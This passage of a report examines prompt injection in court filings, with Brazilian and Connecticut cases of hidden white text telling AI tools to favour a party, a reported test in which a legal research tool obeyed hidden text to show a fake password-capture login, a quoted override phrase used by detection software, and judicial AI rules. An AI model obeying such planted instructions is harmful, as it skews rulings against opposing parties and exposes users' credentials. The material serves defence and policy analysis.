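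The three judges fined the lawyer 10% of the value of the claim for bad-faith litigation, plus R$30,000 for an act against the dignity of justice. They reported the lawyer to the bar, the federal police and federal prosecutors. The judge who wrote the ruling, Léa Nunes, wanted to fine the courier as well, but the other two held that the courier had played no part in it.

The court then granted the appeal. The courier won overtime, compensation for shortened breaks, extra pay for working in the stockroom and a penalty because the severance pay came in instalments. This was roughly the outcome demanded in the hidden sentence, although Nunes wrote that she had ignored it completely.

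The reasons in the ruling make that believable. The trial judge had found the witnesses evenly divided and ruled against the courier, who had the burden of proof. The appeal judges disregarded the employer's witness because he denied bonuses that the employer's own representative had admitted paying. They also accepted less than the courier asked for, finding three late training sessions a year instead of three late meetings a month. But the outcome alone could not show whether the instruction had worked, because the result would have been the same whether the appeal was sound or an AI system had followed the instruction.

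### White space in Connecticut

In November 2025 Scott Schlegel, an appeals judge in Louisiana, asked whether litigants would start hiding instructions to courts' AI tools, and hoped they would not. On 24 July 2026 Matthew Elliott hid such instructions in a motion, according to Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One*. Elliott, who had no lawyer, was suing the New York Bariatric Group in Connecticut over alleged privacy violations and discrimination. A clerk had denied Elliott's earlier motion for a default, and the new motion contained tiny white text telling any AI model to agree with the filing and treat the clerk's decision as an error.

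The court wrote in its order summoning Elliott to explain that two filings seemed to have extra white space and that close review had revealed the text. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, which quotes the order, credits someone working for the court with noticing it, while Bush and Gray and the law firm Alston & Bird credit the judge, Walter Spader. The quoted passage doesn't name anyone. A person rather than software noticed the gap, and it may well have been Spader, since he read the motion on paper.

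In a notice of 31 July, the court warned the parties against concealing text. Elliott hid more text on 3 and 4 August, including a link to a video and a greeting expressing hope that the reader could not see it, according to QLS Proctor's *Self-rep sanctioned for hiding AI prompts in pleadings* (2026).

Spader ruled on 6 August. Connecticut had adopted a rule on generative AI that June, but the rule only requires people to verify what their own AI tools produce. It does not cover attempts to manipulate someone else's. Spader therefore relied on the good-faith certification required with every filing, the duty of candour, and the court's inherent authority over its own proceedings. He found no American decision on the point and cited the Parauapebas ruling, which he had translated with Google's Gemini (Berman, 2026, *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*).

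The suit continues, but Elliott lost the right to file electronically and must now bring paper documents to the clerk's office. Spader called this restriction the narrowest measure that would reliably work. Elliott objected, telling 404 Media that clerks scan paper filings, so the order would not necessarily keep hidden text out.

The instruction had no effect, because Connecticut's courts do not use AI to review filings and Spader had denied the motion after reading a printed copy. He imposed sanctions for the attempt, which he considered wrong whether or not an AI system read the text.

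### Is it like a secret approach to the judge?

Spader compared the hidden text to an ex parte communication, in which one party contacts the judge without the other's knowledge. The comparison fits in the most important respect, because the other side could not see the text and so had no chance to answer it.

The comparison fits less well in other respects. A judge who receives a private letter knows about it and can disclose it or refuse to read it. Hidden text bypasses the judge as well as the opposing party, which is arguably worse. Spader recognised this. His other comparison, with an automated agent that secretly contacts a juror, is closer.

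A right of reply is little use to someone who doesn't know the hidden text exists, even if that text is in the public court file. Elliott could argue that the text was never really secret, since 404 Media's reporters found it by downloading the documents.

The comparison also does not cover text aimed at an opponent's AI system, as the instruction in Parauapebas may have been. An opponent does not decide the case, so interfering with their AI system is closer to fraud than to a private word with the judge. The duty of good faith covers both situations, and Spader's ruling applies to text aimed at any reader's AI system.

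### The audit defence

Elliott told the court that the text was an audit by a "dutiful citizen". Some of the court's orders had consisted only of the word "DENIED", and Elliott reasonably wanted to know whether anyone had read the motions. Elliott told 404 Media that the only possible results were that the court had no AI system and nobody would ever find the text, or that a system would encounter the text and confirm that the system existed.

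This leaves out the fact that a person found the text. It also leaves out the danger that an AI system would obey it and slant what the judge read without anyone noticing.

The text was badly designed for an audit, because neither ruling would have shown whether AI was involved. A judge working without AI might have agreed with the motion, and an AI system might not have followed the hidden instructions. An honest test also would not have asked for a ruling that benefited Elliott, who was running it.

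Spader did not believe the explanation. He pointed out that Elliott could have raised the subject in visible text, and called it "stunning" that the hidden messages continued after the warning. Elliott said the later messages were jokes.

### Brazil's higher courts

More cases followed in Brazil, including the first in the Supreme Court. Estado de Minas describes these five:

| Court | What the hidden text asked for | Response |
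|---|---|---|
| STJ, Sixth Panel | An interpretation favouring the defence in a criminal appeal | Reports to the bar and federal prosecutors |
| STJ, Second Panel | Not reported | Fine on a municipality of 10% of the value of the case |
| Supreme Court, Justice Zanin | A decision granting the appeal | Fine of two minimum monthly wages; reports to the bar and federal prosecutors |
| Supreme Court, Justice Moraes | Refusal of "all GPT commands" | R$5,000 fine on the lawyer; reports to the bar and federal prosecutors |
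| São Paulo labour court | A draft ruling dismissing the claim | Fine of ten minimum monthly wages on two lawyers |

The lawyer in Zanin's case admitted hiding the text and blamed "anguish", and Zanin denied using AI to write his votes (Macia, 2026, *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso*). Moraes fined a lawyer for prompt injection in the defence of someone accused over the attempted coup of 8 January 2023 (Maia, 2026, *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection*). A security module in the Supreme Court's AI platform had detected the hidden text in that lawyer's filing.

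The lawyer in Moraes's case claimed not to know what the filing contained, but Moraes rejected the claim. Lawyers can file hidden text unknowingly, because they reuse templates and other people's drafts that may contain it. The command in this case was unusual because it contained no request for a particular ruling, and it might only have stopped an AI system from processing the document.

The sanctions are not very consistent. The Parauapebas fine was almost 17 times the one Moraes imposed, largely because fines set as a percentage of the claim depend on how much money is at stake, not on how dangerous the text was. The courts in Parauapebas and Bahia did not penalize the clients, but the STJ's Second Panel fined the municipality for a filing its attorney had signed, so the public will presumably pay. Nobody has reported that hidden text changed the result in any of the five cases.

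### How often does it work?

No published study appears to have measured how often hidden instructions in court filings succeed. In a single test, 404 Media gave ChatGPT Elliott's motion and asked for a decision. ChatGPT ruled against the motion and, when asked about hidden text, said it had noticed the instruction and ignored it.

A single trial is very weak evidence that a tool ignores hidden instructions. A model that follows them half the time would pass half of all single trials. To be 95% confident that a tool follows fewer than one hidden instruction in 100, a court would need about 300 independent trials without a failure, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The trials would have to cover many kinds of hidden text, since a determined litigant will try wording the court has not tested.

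ChatGPT's statement that the instruction had no influence is not proof either, because models' accounts of what influenced them are unreliable. A better test would be to run the same motion through the tool many times, both with and without the hidden text, and compare how often it recommends granting the motion.

Hidden text has worked against at least one commercial legal tool. In December 2025, researchers at the security company PromptArmor tested Vincent AI, the RAG tool that had not added hallucinations in an earlier trial with law students. A document with hidden text made it display a fake login screen that would have sent the user's password to an attacker. Its maker, vLex, has since fixed the flaw. The test shows that a legal research product could follow instructions from a document its user had asked it to read, although the researchers sought a password rather than a favourable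 summary, and the Mondaq article on the test gives no success rate.

### The filings nobody caught

*STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais* (Bonin, 2026) reports that the STJ had found hidden commands in at least 40 filings by 11 November. No known case involved a changed outcome, but this is only weakly reassuring because every case described here, including these, is an attempt that somebody caught. A successful instruction might leave only a plausible summary and a ruling with ordinary reasons.

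The known attempts were also mostly crude. White text shows up as soon as someone changes its colour, and Elliott's left a visible gap on the page. Lerer points out that subtler methods exist, and that courts without a way to detect them cannot know whether parties are using them. The 11 cases reported to the STJ in May are a warning, because lawyers outside the court reported them after it had decided the cases.

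A court could estimate how many attempts it misses by searching the same set of filings in two independent ways. If the first search finds n₁ filings with hidden text, the second finds n₂, and m appear in both, the estimated total is:

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

In a made-up example, software finds 40 cases of hidden text and a separate manual check finds 30, 20 of which the software also found. The estimated total is 60. The two searches together found 50, so about ten remain undetected. The true number would probably be higher, because text hidden well enough to escape one search is more likely to escape the other.

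To tell whether the hidden text had worked, the court would need to know what its AI tool had shown the judge at the time, as well as finding the text. The STJ could rerun STJ Logos on the 11 decided cases, with and without the hidden text. But if the court has changed the system since those decisions, the new results may not match what the judges saw. It would then need the old version or a record of its answers.

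## Which tool designs and working methods protect the decision?

In an invented example, a party's hidden text reaches the court's model in 50% of attempts and shifts the model's answer in 40% of those, and the judge adopts the shifted answer in 30% of the cases where it shifts. Then 6% of attempts succeed (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3). Halving any one of these rates lowers this to 3%, so a court could apparently just reduce whichever rate is cheapest to reduce.

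But improving one step can make another worse. Suppose the court buys screening software that cuts the share of attempts reaching the model to 25%. If judges trust the software and check less, they might adopt 60% of shifted answers instead of 30%. The success rate is then 6% again (0.25 × 0.4 × 0.6). The software may also stop mostly clumsy attempts. If the remaining attempts shift the answer 60% of the time instead of 40%, the success rate falls only to 4.5%, even if judges check as carefully as before.

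Each warning also gives the judge something more to check, and if most are false alarms, judges may start to ignore them. Raji and Liu raised a similar possibility about risk scores. But a judge who learns that a party hid text in one filing will probably read that party's other filings more closely.

A slanted argument made openly always reaches the model, because the court wants the model to read what the parties argue. Safeguards can therefore only affect how the model answers and how the judge responds.

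| Safeguard | Acts on | How far tested |
|---|---|---|
| Screening for hidden text | Filing | In use in courts; error rates measured only in the laboratory |
| Reading only the visible page | Filing | In commercial use; no test data from the vendor |
| Supplying legal doctrine | Answer | Laboratory, but not against manipulation |
| Checking quotes against the file | Answer | Laboratory, with law students and real court files |
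| Fixed answer format | Answer | Proposed |
| Asking again with the parties' order swapped | Answer | Proposed; order effects measured in the laboratory |
| Asking a second model | Answer | Proposed |
| Deciding before seeing the advice | Judge | Laboratory, with mixed results |
| Targeted training | Judge | Courts, though not for the accuracy of rulings |
| Arguments for both sides | Judge | Proposed for judges |
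| Planted test errors | Judge | Proposed for courts; a standard way to measure over-reliance in the laboratory |

### Comparing the page with the text behind it

A PDF contains text that software can extract, along with instructions for drawing the page. The extracted words usually match the visible ones. Screening software looks for words it can extract but a reader can't see.

Reporters did this by hand with the Connecticut motion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Plaintiff busted trying to use AI prompt injection to win court case*. They pasted the heading and first paragraph into a word processor and deleted everything they could read in the original, which left only the hidden instruction.

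*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) automates the comparison between a document's extracted text and the text visible on the page. The program first searches the extracted text for passages that resemble any of ten typical phrases, such as "ignore all previous instructions". When it finds one, it converts that part of the page to an image and uses optical character recognition (OCR) to read the text in the image. If any of the passage's extracted words are missing from the OCR result, the program lists them and raises an alarm.

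This suits court filings, which are full of visible demands. A line in black type asking the court to grant the appeal would not raise an alarm, even if it resembled an instruction. The comparison also works however someone hid the words. In 26 test documents, the program caught white text, tiny text, text behind a picture and text beyond the edge of the page, among other tricks.

PhantomLint also found the hidden instruction in all 113 real documents that contained one, mostly CVs and academic papers. It raised three false alarms in 3,257 conference papers (0.09%). The perfect detection rate overstates how well the program works, because Murray found most of the 113 documents by searching the web for phrases like those on the program's list. A sentence in Portuguese asking a labour court to grant every request might not resemble any phrase on that list. A court could write its own list,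 or flag every mismatch and accept more false alarms.

Many existing filters check only the extracted text, without its colour, size or position. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, measured how this affects detection. They generated 29,322 one-page PDFs, a third of them with hidden instructions, and kept 2,919 for the final test. Given only the extracted text, a detector called PromptGuard found about a quarter of the 973 test files with hidden instructions. A detector that also used information about how each file draws its text missed two.

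That second detector raised 78 false alarms on 1,946 harmless files, or 4%. The published figures imply that nearly all of them came from harmless files made to match the ones with hidden instructions, so the rate on ordinary filings might be much lower. The false-alarm rate matters a great deal because hidden text is rare. If a court received 100,000 filings, 40 of them with hidden instructions, a rate of 0.09% would produce about 90 false alarms, while a rate of 4% would produce about 4,000. At the 4% rate, roughly 99 in every 100 alarms would be false.

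Neither experiment used court filings, and the detector did badly on one unfamiliar trick. Thienpreecha and Subramanian tested it on acrostics, which spell out a message in the first letters of words or lines. It scored the altered file higher than the harmless version only 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Courts already use screening, and Galileu raised alerts in both Parauapebas and Bahia. According to the STJ's *Ata da Reunião da Comissão de Tecnologia* (2026), the minutes of an August meeting, the court's AI machines already help analyse prompt injection. These cases show that screening can catch real attempts, but they don't give a detection rate.

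Another design avoids reading hidden text, so the software doesn't have to recognise an instruction in it. In *When a filing says one thing to the judge*, Thomson Reuters says its CoCounsel assistant puts Word and PDF files through OCR, so white text never reaches the model. But OCR can pick up text that people would miss. Murray found that an OCR program could read almost-white letters on a white page, and had to blur faint areas of the image to prevent this. Thomson Reuters gives no test results.

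Discarding hidden text also leaves the court unaware that a party tried to manipulate it. CNJ's *Nota Técnica N. 2635739* (2026), the June note on hidden commands, recommends that software keep suspicious text away from the model but preserve it, with its page number and the reason for separating it. The court should then record the discovery in the case file. CNJ also wants courts to keep the model's version, instructions, inputs and answers after an incident, so they can rerun the query.

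Screening for hidden text does not catch weak arguments or instructions printed in plain view. If the builder's lawyer adds six weak arguments in ordinary black type, the page and the extracted text match word for word. They also match when an instruction to an AI system is printed normally on page 400 of an exhibit that nobody reads. PhantomLint would not flag that instruction because it is visible, so courts may want a separate alert for any text addressed to an AI system.

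### Giving the model the court's own doctrine

A model that has to work through established legal tests might be harder to sway with clever wording. *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse, 2026) tested whether giving models legal doctrine brings their decisions and reasons closer to those of a real court. It used freedom of assembly cases from the European Court of Human Rights, in which the Court asks whether the right applies, whether the state interfered with it, whether the interference was justified, and what should follow.

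The researchers tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 on 13 cases that the Court decided after those models' training data ended. They also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and two settings of GPT-5, which they counted as separate models. These newer models may have seen the decisions during training. Each model read a summary of the facts, decided whether the state had violated the right, and wrote a judgment. The researchers tried six ways of supplying doctrine, the first of which was to supply none, and ran everything three times.

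| Doctrine supplied | Outcomes matching the Court's | Quality of the written answer (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 0.64 |
| An outline of the legal test | 75% | 0.64 |
| Passages from the Court's guide | 80% | 0.68 |
| A map of the doctrine | 87% | 0.71 |
| Passages and map, side by side | 90% | 0.71 |
| Passages and map, merged into a plan | 96% | 0.78 |

The passages came from ordinary RAG. The map was a network linking each stage of the legal test to questions, precedents and examples. A model picked relevant starting points in it, and software collected the material connected to them. For the merged plan, GPT-5 turned the passages and the map into a list of questions to answer and precedents to consider. It was instructed not to suggest who should win.

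The outline made no clear difference, possibly because the summaries already contained part of it. The Court's Registry writes these summaries, and the example that Engel and colleagues reproduce ends with questions for the parties, including whether there was an interference and whether the law provided for it.

The merged plan raised accuracy by 23 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 12 to 14 points. The full analysis has 4,914 observations, but they all come from the same 13 cases. Results also varied widely between models. GPT-5 at its higher setting got 11 of the 13 cases right without help, only 7 with the passages from a standard legal search, and all 13 with the plan. GPT-4o, which could not have memorised the decisions, got 10 right without help and all 13 with the passages alone.

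Some of the improvement may come from leaked answers. The guide dates from 2025, after the Court had decided the test cases, and Engel and colleagues do not mention removing references to them. GPT-5 wrote the plan for every model, and its training data may have included some of the decisions. The researchers also do not report how many of the 13 cases ended in a finding of violation. If most did, a model that always answered "violation" would score well.

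The quality score comes mostly from other AI models, which compared each answer with the Court's reasons on eight criteria. The biggest improvements were in citing precedents precisely and naming sources, and a model given paragraph numbers will naturally do better on both. The researchers' combined score, which also includes retrieval, improved more, from 0.48 to 0.70. But the published combined scores for models without retrieval are a quarter lower than the researchers' own definition implies, so they exaggerate the improvement.

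Better reasons were also only a weak sign of a correct outcome. In a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the correct one would have the higher combined score about 60% of the time. A judge who trusted a draft because it was well argued would often be misled.

Engel and colleagues warn that parties may draft submissions to trigger a favourable assessment, and they conclude that legal doctrine is a promising way to contain models. But they did not test manipulated submissions; they gave the models only the Registry's neutral summaries, with no brief from either side and no hidden text. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that supplying well-organised doctrine can improve answers, but no direct evidence that it protects against manipulation.

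A direct test would repeat Suttle and Lillis's contests between strong and weak advocates, with and without the merged plan. If doctrine protects the model, the stronger advocate should win less often when the model has the plan. The court would also have to control where the doctrine came from, since Molfetta and colleagues found that models relied too much on altered legal texts.

CNJ also proposes limiting the form of the answer. A summarising tool would fill in fixed fields, such as the main facts, each request and the disputed points, preferably with page references. Separate software would block or flag phrases such as "I convict" in the output of a tool meant only to summarise. CNJ acknowledges that such filters work better against leaked data and forbidden phrases than against a subtly slanted summary. Still, a required field for the other side's arguments might expose an instruction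 to leave them out.

### Asking again, or asking another model

A court could ask its AI assistant the same question twice, reversing the order of the parties' arguments the second time, and show the judge a recommendation only if the two answers agreed. Suttle and Lillis's results for the large commercial models suggest that the judge would get no recommendation in about 11% to 18% of similar hard cases. Knowing that the answers disagreed would itself be useful to the judge.

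Swapping the order of the briefs can reveal an unstable answer, but not one that is consistently wrong. Better writing in one brief, or white text hidden in the file, may influence the model in either order. Repeating the question in the same order reveals even less, because the model may make the same mistake every time.

Agreement between two different models looks more convincing. How much it means depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose each model is wrong in a share p of cases, and r is the correlation between their errors, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always occur together. If there are only two possible outcomes, both models will be wrong in this share of cases:

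p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If two models are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in 1% of cases. They agree in 82% of cases, and only about 1.2% of the agreed answers are wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong in 5.5% of cases. They then agree in 91% of cases, but a judge who treated agreement as near-certainty would accept a wrong answer in 6% of them.

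Two models are likely to make related errors, because different companies train their models on much of the same text and a court would probably give both models the same extracted file. In the builder's dispute, if the search step misses the email on page 410, both models will probably conclude that the notice was late. Two models may also favour the same advocate, as Suttle and Lillis's judge models tended to.

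A court could estimate the correlation by running both models on closed cases for which people have already written a reliable answer key. It would also need to know how accurate each model is. Without any doctrine, Gemini 3 Pro matched the European Court in about 5 of the 13 cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in all 13, although Claude may have memorised some of them. If two such models disagreed, it would be a mistake to give their answers equal weight. Disagreement is probably most useful as a signal that the judge should read the file without consulting either answer.

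### One recommendation or two arguments?

Brazilian institutions disagree about how well judges can guard against manipulation on their own. CIJMG, the Minas Gerais courts' intelligence centre, calls the judge's conduct the most effective barrier. CNJ considers human review essential but insufficient, and warns that it can become a formality in busy courts unless the system shows its sources and marks suspicious passages. CNJ has the better argument, because even a careful judge may not notice that a summary has left something out.

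Some working methods might still help. Deciding before seeing the AI's advice has had mixed results in the laboratory. Targeted training in Pakistan changed what judges used their assistant for. Judges could also have the assistant argue for both sides instead of recommending an outcome.

Linna and Linna (2025), in *Judicial Requirements for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, suggest using AI as an assistant in simple, repetitive cases and as a "sparring partner" in complex ones, but they did not test this. They point out that judges often have to make a real choice, for example about what is "reasonable", and cannot leave a difficult question open as a scholar can. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence*, argue that a tool's interface affects how judges use what the model writes.

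In the builder's dispute, an assistant acting as a sparring partner might help by also making the best case for the builder. To do that, it would have to look for any notice other than the late letter, so it would be more likely to find the March 3 email. The judge would then have a reason to open page 410.

Arguments for both sides take about twice as long to read and check as a single argument, and they can make a hopeless case look arguable. Suttle and Lillis's models wrote arguments for both sides of every appeal, so a judge can infer little from a fluent argument about whether that side deserves to win. For routine default judgments, a recommendation with quotes is probably more useful.

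It is unclear whether two-sided advice would lead judges to use the evidence more. Warren and colleagues found that people used the evidence less when they had a written explanation. Two conflicting explanations might prompt a judge to check the file to settle the conflict, or they might seem so complete that the judge doesn't open it. A study could test this by randomly assigning judges to receive no advice, one recommendation or two opposing arguments on the same closed files. Some of the advice would have to be wrong, and the study would need to report judges' accuracy separately for right and wrong advice, along with the time they took.

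### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Ordinary review gives a court little idea of how well that review works. If an assistant is wrong in 2% of cases and a judge sees 50 recommendations a year, the judge will see about one wrong recommendation a year, and if the judge misses it, quite possibly nobody will find out.

A court could plant known errors, such as a false payment date in a summary, and count how many its reviewers catch. A reviewer who caught 14 of 20 planted errors would have a detection rate of 70%, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way, which is far too imprecise for ranking individual judges. Planting 300 errors across the court would reduce the margin to about five points, which is precise enough to show whether the court's review works.

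The court can also use the detection rate to estimate the number of real errors roughly. If reviewers catch 70% of planted errors and have found 14 real ones, there were probably about 20 real errors, of which six got through. This assumes that real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones, so the court would have to base the planted errors on mistakes its assistant has actually made.

Planted errors may also make people more careful, because the court can tell the judge about a mistake as soon as the judge accepts it. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people solving puzzles rejected wrong advice more often when they were paid and got immediate feedback, although the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the feedback alone.

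CNJ recommends similar tests for the software. Its auditors would give the system documents containing hidden text and misleading metadata. They would repeat the tests over time, because very short tests can give false reassurance. CNJ also recommends training judges and staff to spot manipulated answers, but does not propose testing them with planted errors.

Planting errors in live cases is dangerous because one might end up in a ruling. The software could reveal each error before the judge can sign, though a court would need great confidence in that software. Using closed files is safer, but reviewers who know they are being tested will probably look harder than usual, so the results would overstate how well they normally catch errors.

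Planted errors can also test only for mistakes somebody has thought of. In *the tool followed my instructions*, the Louisiana appeals judge Schlegel describes an AI tool that did exactly what the judge had asked but missed that the dispute might be moot, meaning a ruling could no longer make any practical difference. An experienced law clerk noticed the problem without being told to look for it. Schlegel could add a mootness check to the tool's instructions, which might help the next time that issue comes up.

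## What do courts and legislators require?

The rules on judges' use of AI include almost none of the safeguards that researchers have tested or proposed. For example, none of the rules described below requires a court to plant test errors or ask its AI assistant the same question twice. The rules rely mainly on an older safeguard, holding the judge who signs a ruling responsible for it.

The rules agree that judges remain responsible for their work when they use AI. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary holds judges in England and Wales personally responsible for everything issued in their name. The Quebec courts' *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, which the province's four chief justices signed on 31 August 2026, leave the judge fully responsible for the facts, the reasoning and every citation. The Canadian Press translates one line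 as "No error can be attributed to the tool used." The South African judiciary has not finished its AI policy, but Judge Ingrid Opperman wrote that responsibility for accuracy "rests with the author", according to *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* (Mawson, 2026).

This settles who is responsible for an error once someone has found it, but does little to help anyone find it. Losing parties generally cannot sue a judge over a ruling, so their remedy is to appeal, and the debtors in Los Angeles who never respond to a lawsuit are unlikely to do that.

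The rules differ more in what a judge may delegate and what the parties learn about it:

| Rules | Main limit on use | Review | What the parties learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Legal research and analysis not recommended | Judge reads the underlying documents and verifies every output | No general duty to tell them |
| Quebec courts | No legal reasoning, weighing of evidence or drafting of reasons | Full check against the source | No duty to tell them |
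| Canadian Judicial Council | No deciding of facts, law, credibility, guilt or sentence | Independent verification of high-risk uses | Usually nothing about a judge's own use, but courts must be open about their tools |
| Los Angeles pilot | Mainly civil motions | Judge reviews and edits each draft | Only whether AI wrote an entire document |
| Brazil | Judge must make the final decision | Judge checks and revises | Judge may mention it |
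| European Union, from December 2027 | Assistance allowed, with strict duties | Oversight by competent people | Individuals learn that the court uses the system |

### How much a judge may delegate

The English guidance recommends against using AI for legal analysis because the public chatbots of October 2025 "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". That reason will no longer apply once chatbots can produce convincing analysis, and models have improved a good deal since then. The guidance also recommends against using AI for legal research, except to remind judges of material they would recognise as correct. Legal research was the most common use of AI among the American federal judges surveyed in December 2025.

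Other limits apply regardless of how good the models are. Birss's position statement of October 2026, as quoted by Legal Cheek, states that AI tools must not "displace judicial reasoning, analysis or discretion". In *Ishfaq Ahmed v. Mushtaq Ahmed*, Pakistan's Supreme Court accepted AI as an aid to judges but not as a replacement for their reasoning, and recommended that the country's judicial policy bodies draw up guidelines. The Quebec chief justices call judging an exclusively human act.

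Quebec's guidelines are the strictest of these, though they are not an absolute ban. The chief justices describe them as recommendations and list legal reasoning, assessing credibility and drafting reasons under "uses not recommended", but write a few lines later that AI "must not" serve these purposes. Judges may use AI for a strictly descriptive summary, a search within a specified document, or a chronology of facts they have already identified.

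The guidelines separate these permitted uses from the others by distinguishing two kinds of selection. Descriptive selection reproduces what someone said or wrote, and in what order, so a reader can check it against the source. Normative selection determines what is relevant, decisive or credible, and only the judge may do it.

The distinction is hard to apply to a long file. A five-page summary of a thousand pages leaves out nearly everything, and choosing what to keep means judging relevance. If the tool drops the manager's remark about "fresh energy", it has made a normative selection, even if every sentence in the summary is descriptive. The rule on chronologies avoids this problem but gives up much of the benefit. In the builder's dispute, a chronology of facts the judge had already identified could not have included the March 3 email, because the judge did not know about it.

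Dmitry Shniger, a Toronto lawyer quoted in Vernier (2026), *Des balises IA qui disent surtout quoi ne pas faire*, agrees with the substance of the guidelines but objects that they leave out what AI does well, which is finding inconsistencies. The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees the country's federally appointed judges, took a different approach in the second edition of its own guidelines, issued on 20 October. According to Droit-inc's *IA : le Conseil canadien de la magistrature trace la ligne rouge* (2026), the new edition sorts uses of AI into permitted, high-risk and prohibited. Judges may use AI to look for inconsistencies in the evidence, which is a high-risk use, if they verify the results independently.

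Judges of Quebec's Superior Court and Court of Appeal come under both the federal guidelines and those of the Quebec courts. The federal guidelines allow them to use an AI assistant to compare a witness's two statements, but the Quebec courts' self-assessment form advises against asking a tool to evaluate coherence. The federal guidelines are stricter about court documents, which they prohibit judges from putting into tools outside the court's control. Quebec's courts had no approved tool when they issued their guidelines, so these judges could use AI for very little work on a case file under the two sets of guidelines.

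### Time to review

The English guidance requires judges always to read the underlying documents, and the position statement adds that they must review, verify and approve every output they use. Reading the documents is the clearest protection against a summary that leaves something out, but it also removes most of the time saving. In the earlier invented example, the file took 60 minutes to read and its summary took five, so a judge who reads both spends 65 minutes before checking anything. The summary may still make up those five minutes later, when the judge needs to find a passage or write up the facts.

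In their guidelines, the Quebec courts require a full check of everything the tool generates, and acknowledge that checking can cancel out the apparent gain in efficiency. But none of these rules gives judges more time to check. Courts usually buy AI assistants to get through more cases. If a court raises judges' targets because it has bought one, they will be under pressure to check less.

The Los Angeles requirement is even looser. Court officials told the Los Angeles Times that judges in the pilot must "review and edit the draft" before adopting a tentative ruling. A judge who rewrites two clumsy sentences has edited the draft but may not have opened any of the sources. A more useful rule would specify what to check, such as every citation and every date that affects the outcome, and would require the court to measure how long those checks take before setting caseloads.

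Reviewing a draft carefully also does not undo its influence on the judge. The Quebec guidelines list anchoring among the risks that judges should be able to recognise. Their self-assessment form, which is optional and has no legal force, asks whether the judge analysed the case before consulting the tool and kept a record of that analysis. This is one of the few places where a court's rules reflect the research on whether people should decide before or after seeing advice, although the laboratory results on deciding first were mixed. The question suits drafting better than summarising, since a judge can hardly analyse a case before learning what is in the file.

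### The European Union's high-risk category

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a set of facts. Purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments, are not included. The definition depends on a system's intended use, so it fits a purpose-built court assistant better than a general chatbot that a judge uses without telling anyone.

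Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to stay aware that they may rely on the output automatically or too much (automation bias).

Legislation rarely names a psychological effect, and automation bias is a good choice. But the article sets a low standard, because a judge can know about automation bias in general and still accept a particular wrong date. The Act does not require courts to measure how often their judges accept wrong recommendations.

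The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force six days earlier and moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The legislators cited delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. They chose a fixed date instead of waiting for the standards, so Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension.

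A system already in use before December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly after that. But the 2024 text required systems intended for public authorities to comply by August 2030 in any case. A court that installs an assistant in 2027 and doesn't change its design could therefore use it for some time before the duties apply.

### Approved tools and training

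A rule against unapproved tools works better if the court supplies an approved one. Slaw's *Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2024 UNESCO survey in which 83% of the judges who used AI had found free or commercial tools themselves. Most of the judges surveyed had no official access to AI tools. The column recommends policies that explicitly forbid "shadow" use of unapproved tools, partly because an unapproved chatbot may lack the screening a court can add to its own system.

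That is sensible, but forbidding private tools without offering an alternative may just make judges less willing to admit using them. The Quebec guidelines avoid this by letting judges use outside tools for the few permitted tasks, provided the settings stop the provider from training on what they enter. England has gone further in supplying tools. Birss can check a whole judgment with the judiciary's secure chatbot, while the Quebec guidelines don't let judges give draft judgments to an AI tool even for a language check. All oversight of new tools and pilots in England and Wales now goes through a central steering group, which includes the lead judge for AI.

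California leaves more to each court. The Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, required any court that allows generative AI to adopt a policy first, and CalMatters found that most of the superior courts now have one. The requirement applies only to court staff and to judges' work other than deciding cases. A separate standard for deciding cases describes what judges "should" do, including checking the output and considering whether to disclose it.

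Brazil's rules come closer to a binding national system. According to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix C*, the National Council of Justice allows judges to use AI to support their work, but they remain responsible for the final decision. Under the Council's Resolution 615 of 2025, judges should preferably use tools that the courts supply and monitor, but they may use private ones under certain conditions, including training.

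Few other rules make training a condition of use. The English guidance expects judges to have a basic understanding of a tool before they use it, and the Quebec guidelines commit the courts to offering courses. Shniger wanted training to be compulsory before judges used the tools. The European Union has loosened its requirement: organisations once had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now have to take measures to support that knowledge, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). People who oversee high-risk systems must still be competent to do so.

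Training is no substitute for review, however, since the trained judges in Pakistan also used their assistant far more.

### Stricter rules for lawyers

Most of the rules that carry penalties apply to the parties and their lawyers. In England, the Administrative Court's 2026 guide to judicial review requires reasonable care with AI tools. Penalties for carelessness range from paying costs to contempt of court and referral to the police, according to *New Judicial Review Guidance Explained* (Lancefield, 2026). In October the Civil Justice Council, an advisory body, recommended that witnesses certify that AI did not generate or influence the substance of their statements, and that experts declare any AI use that generated or influenced the substance of their evidence. The council's terms of reference did not cover judges' use of AI, according to *AI In Court* (Gowling WLG, 2026).

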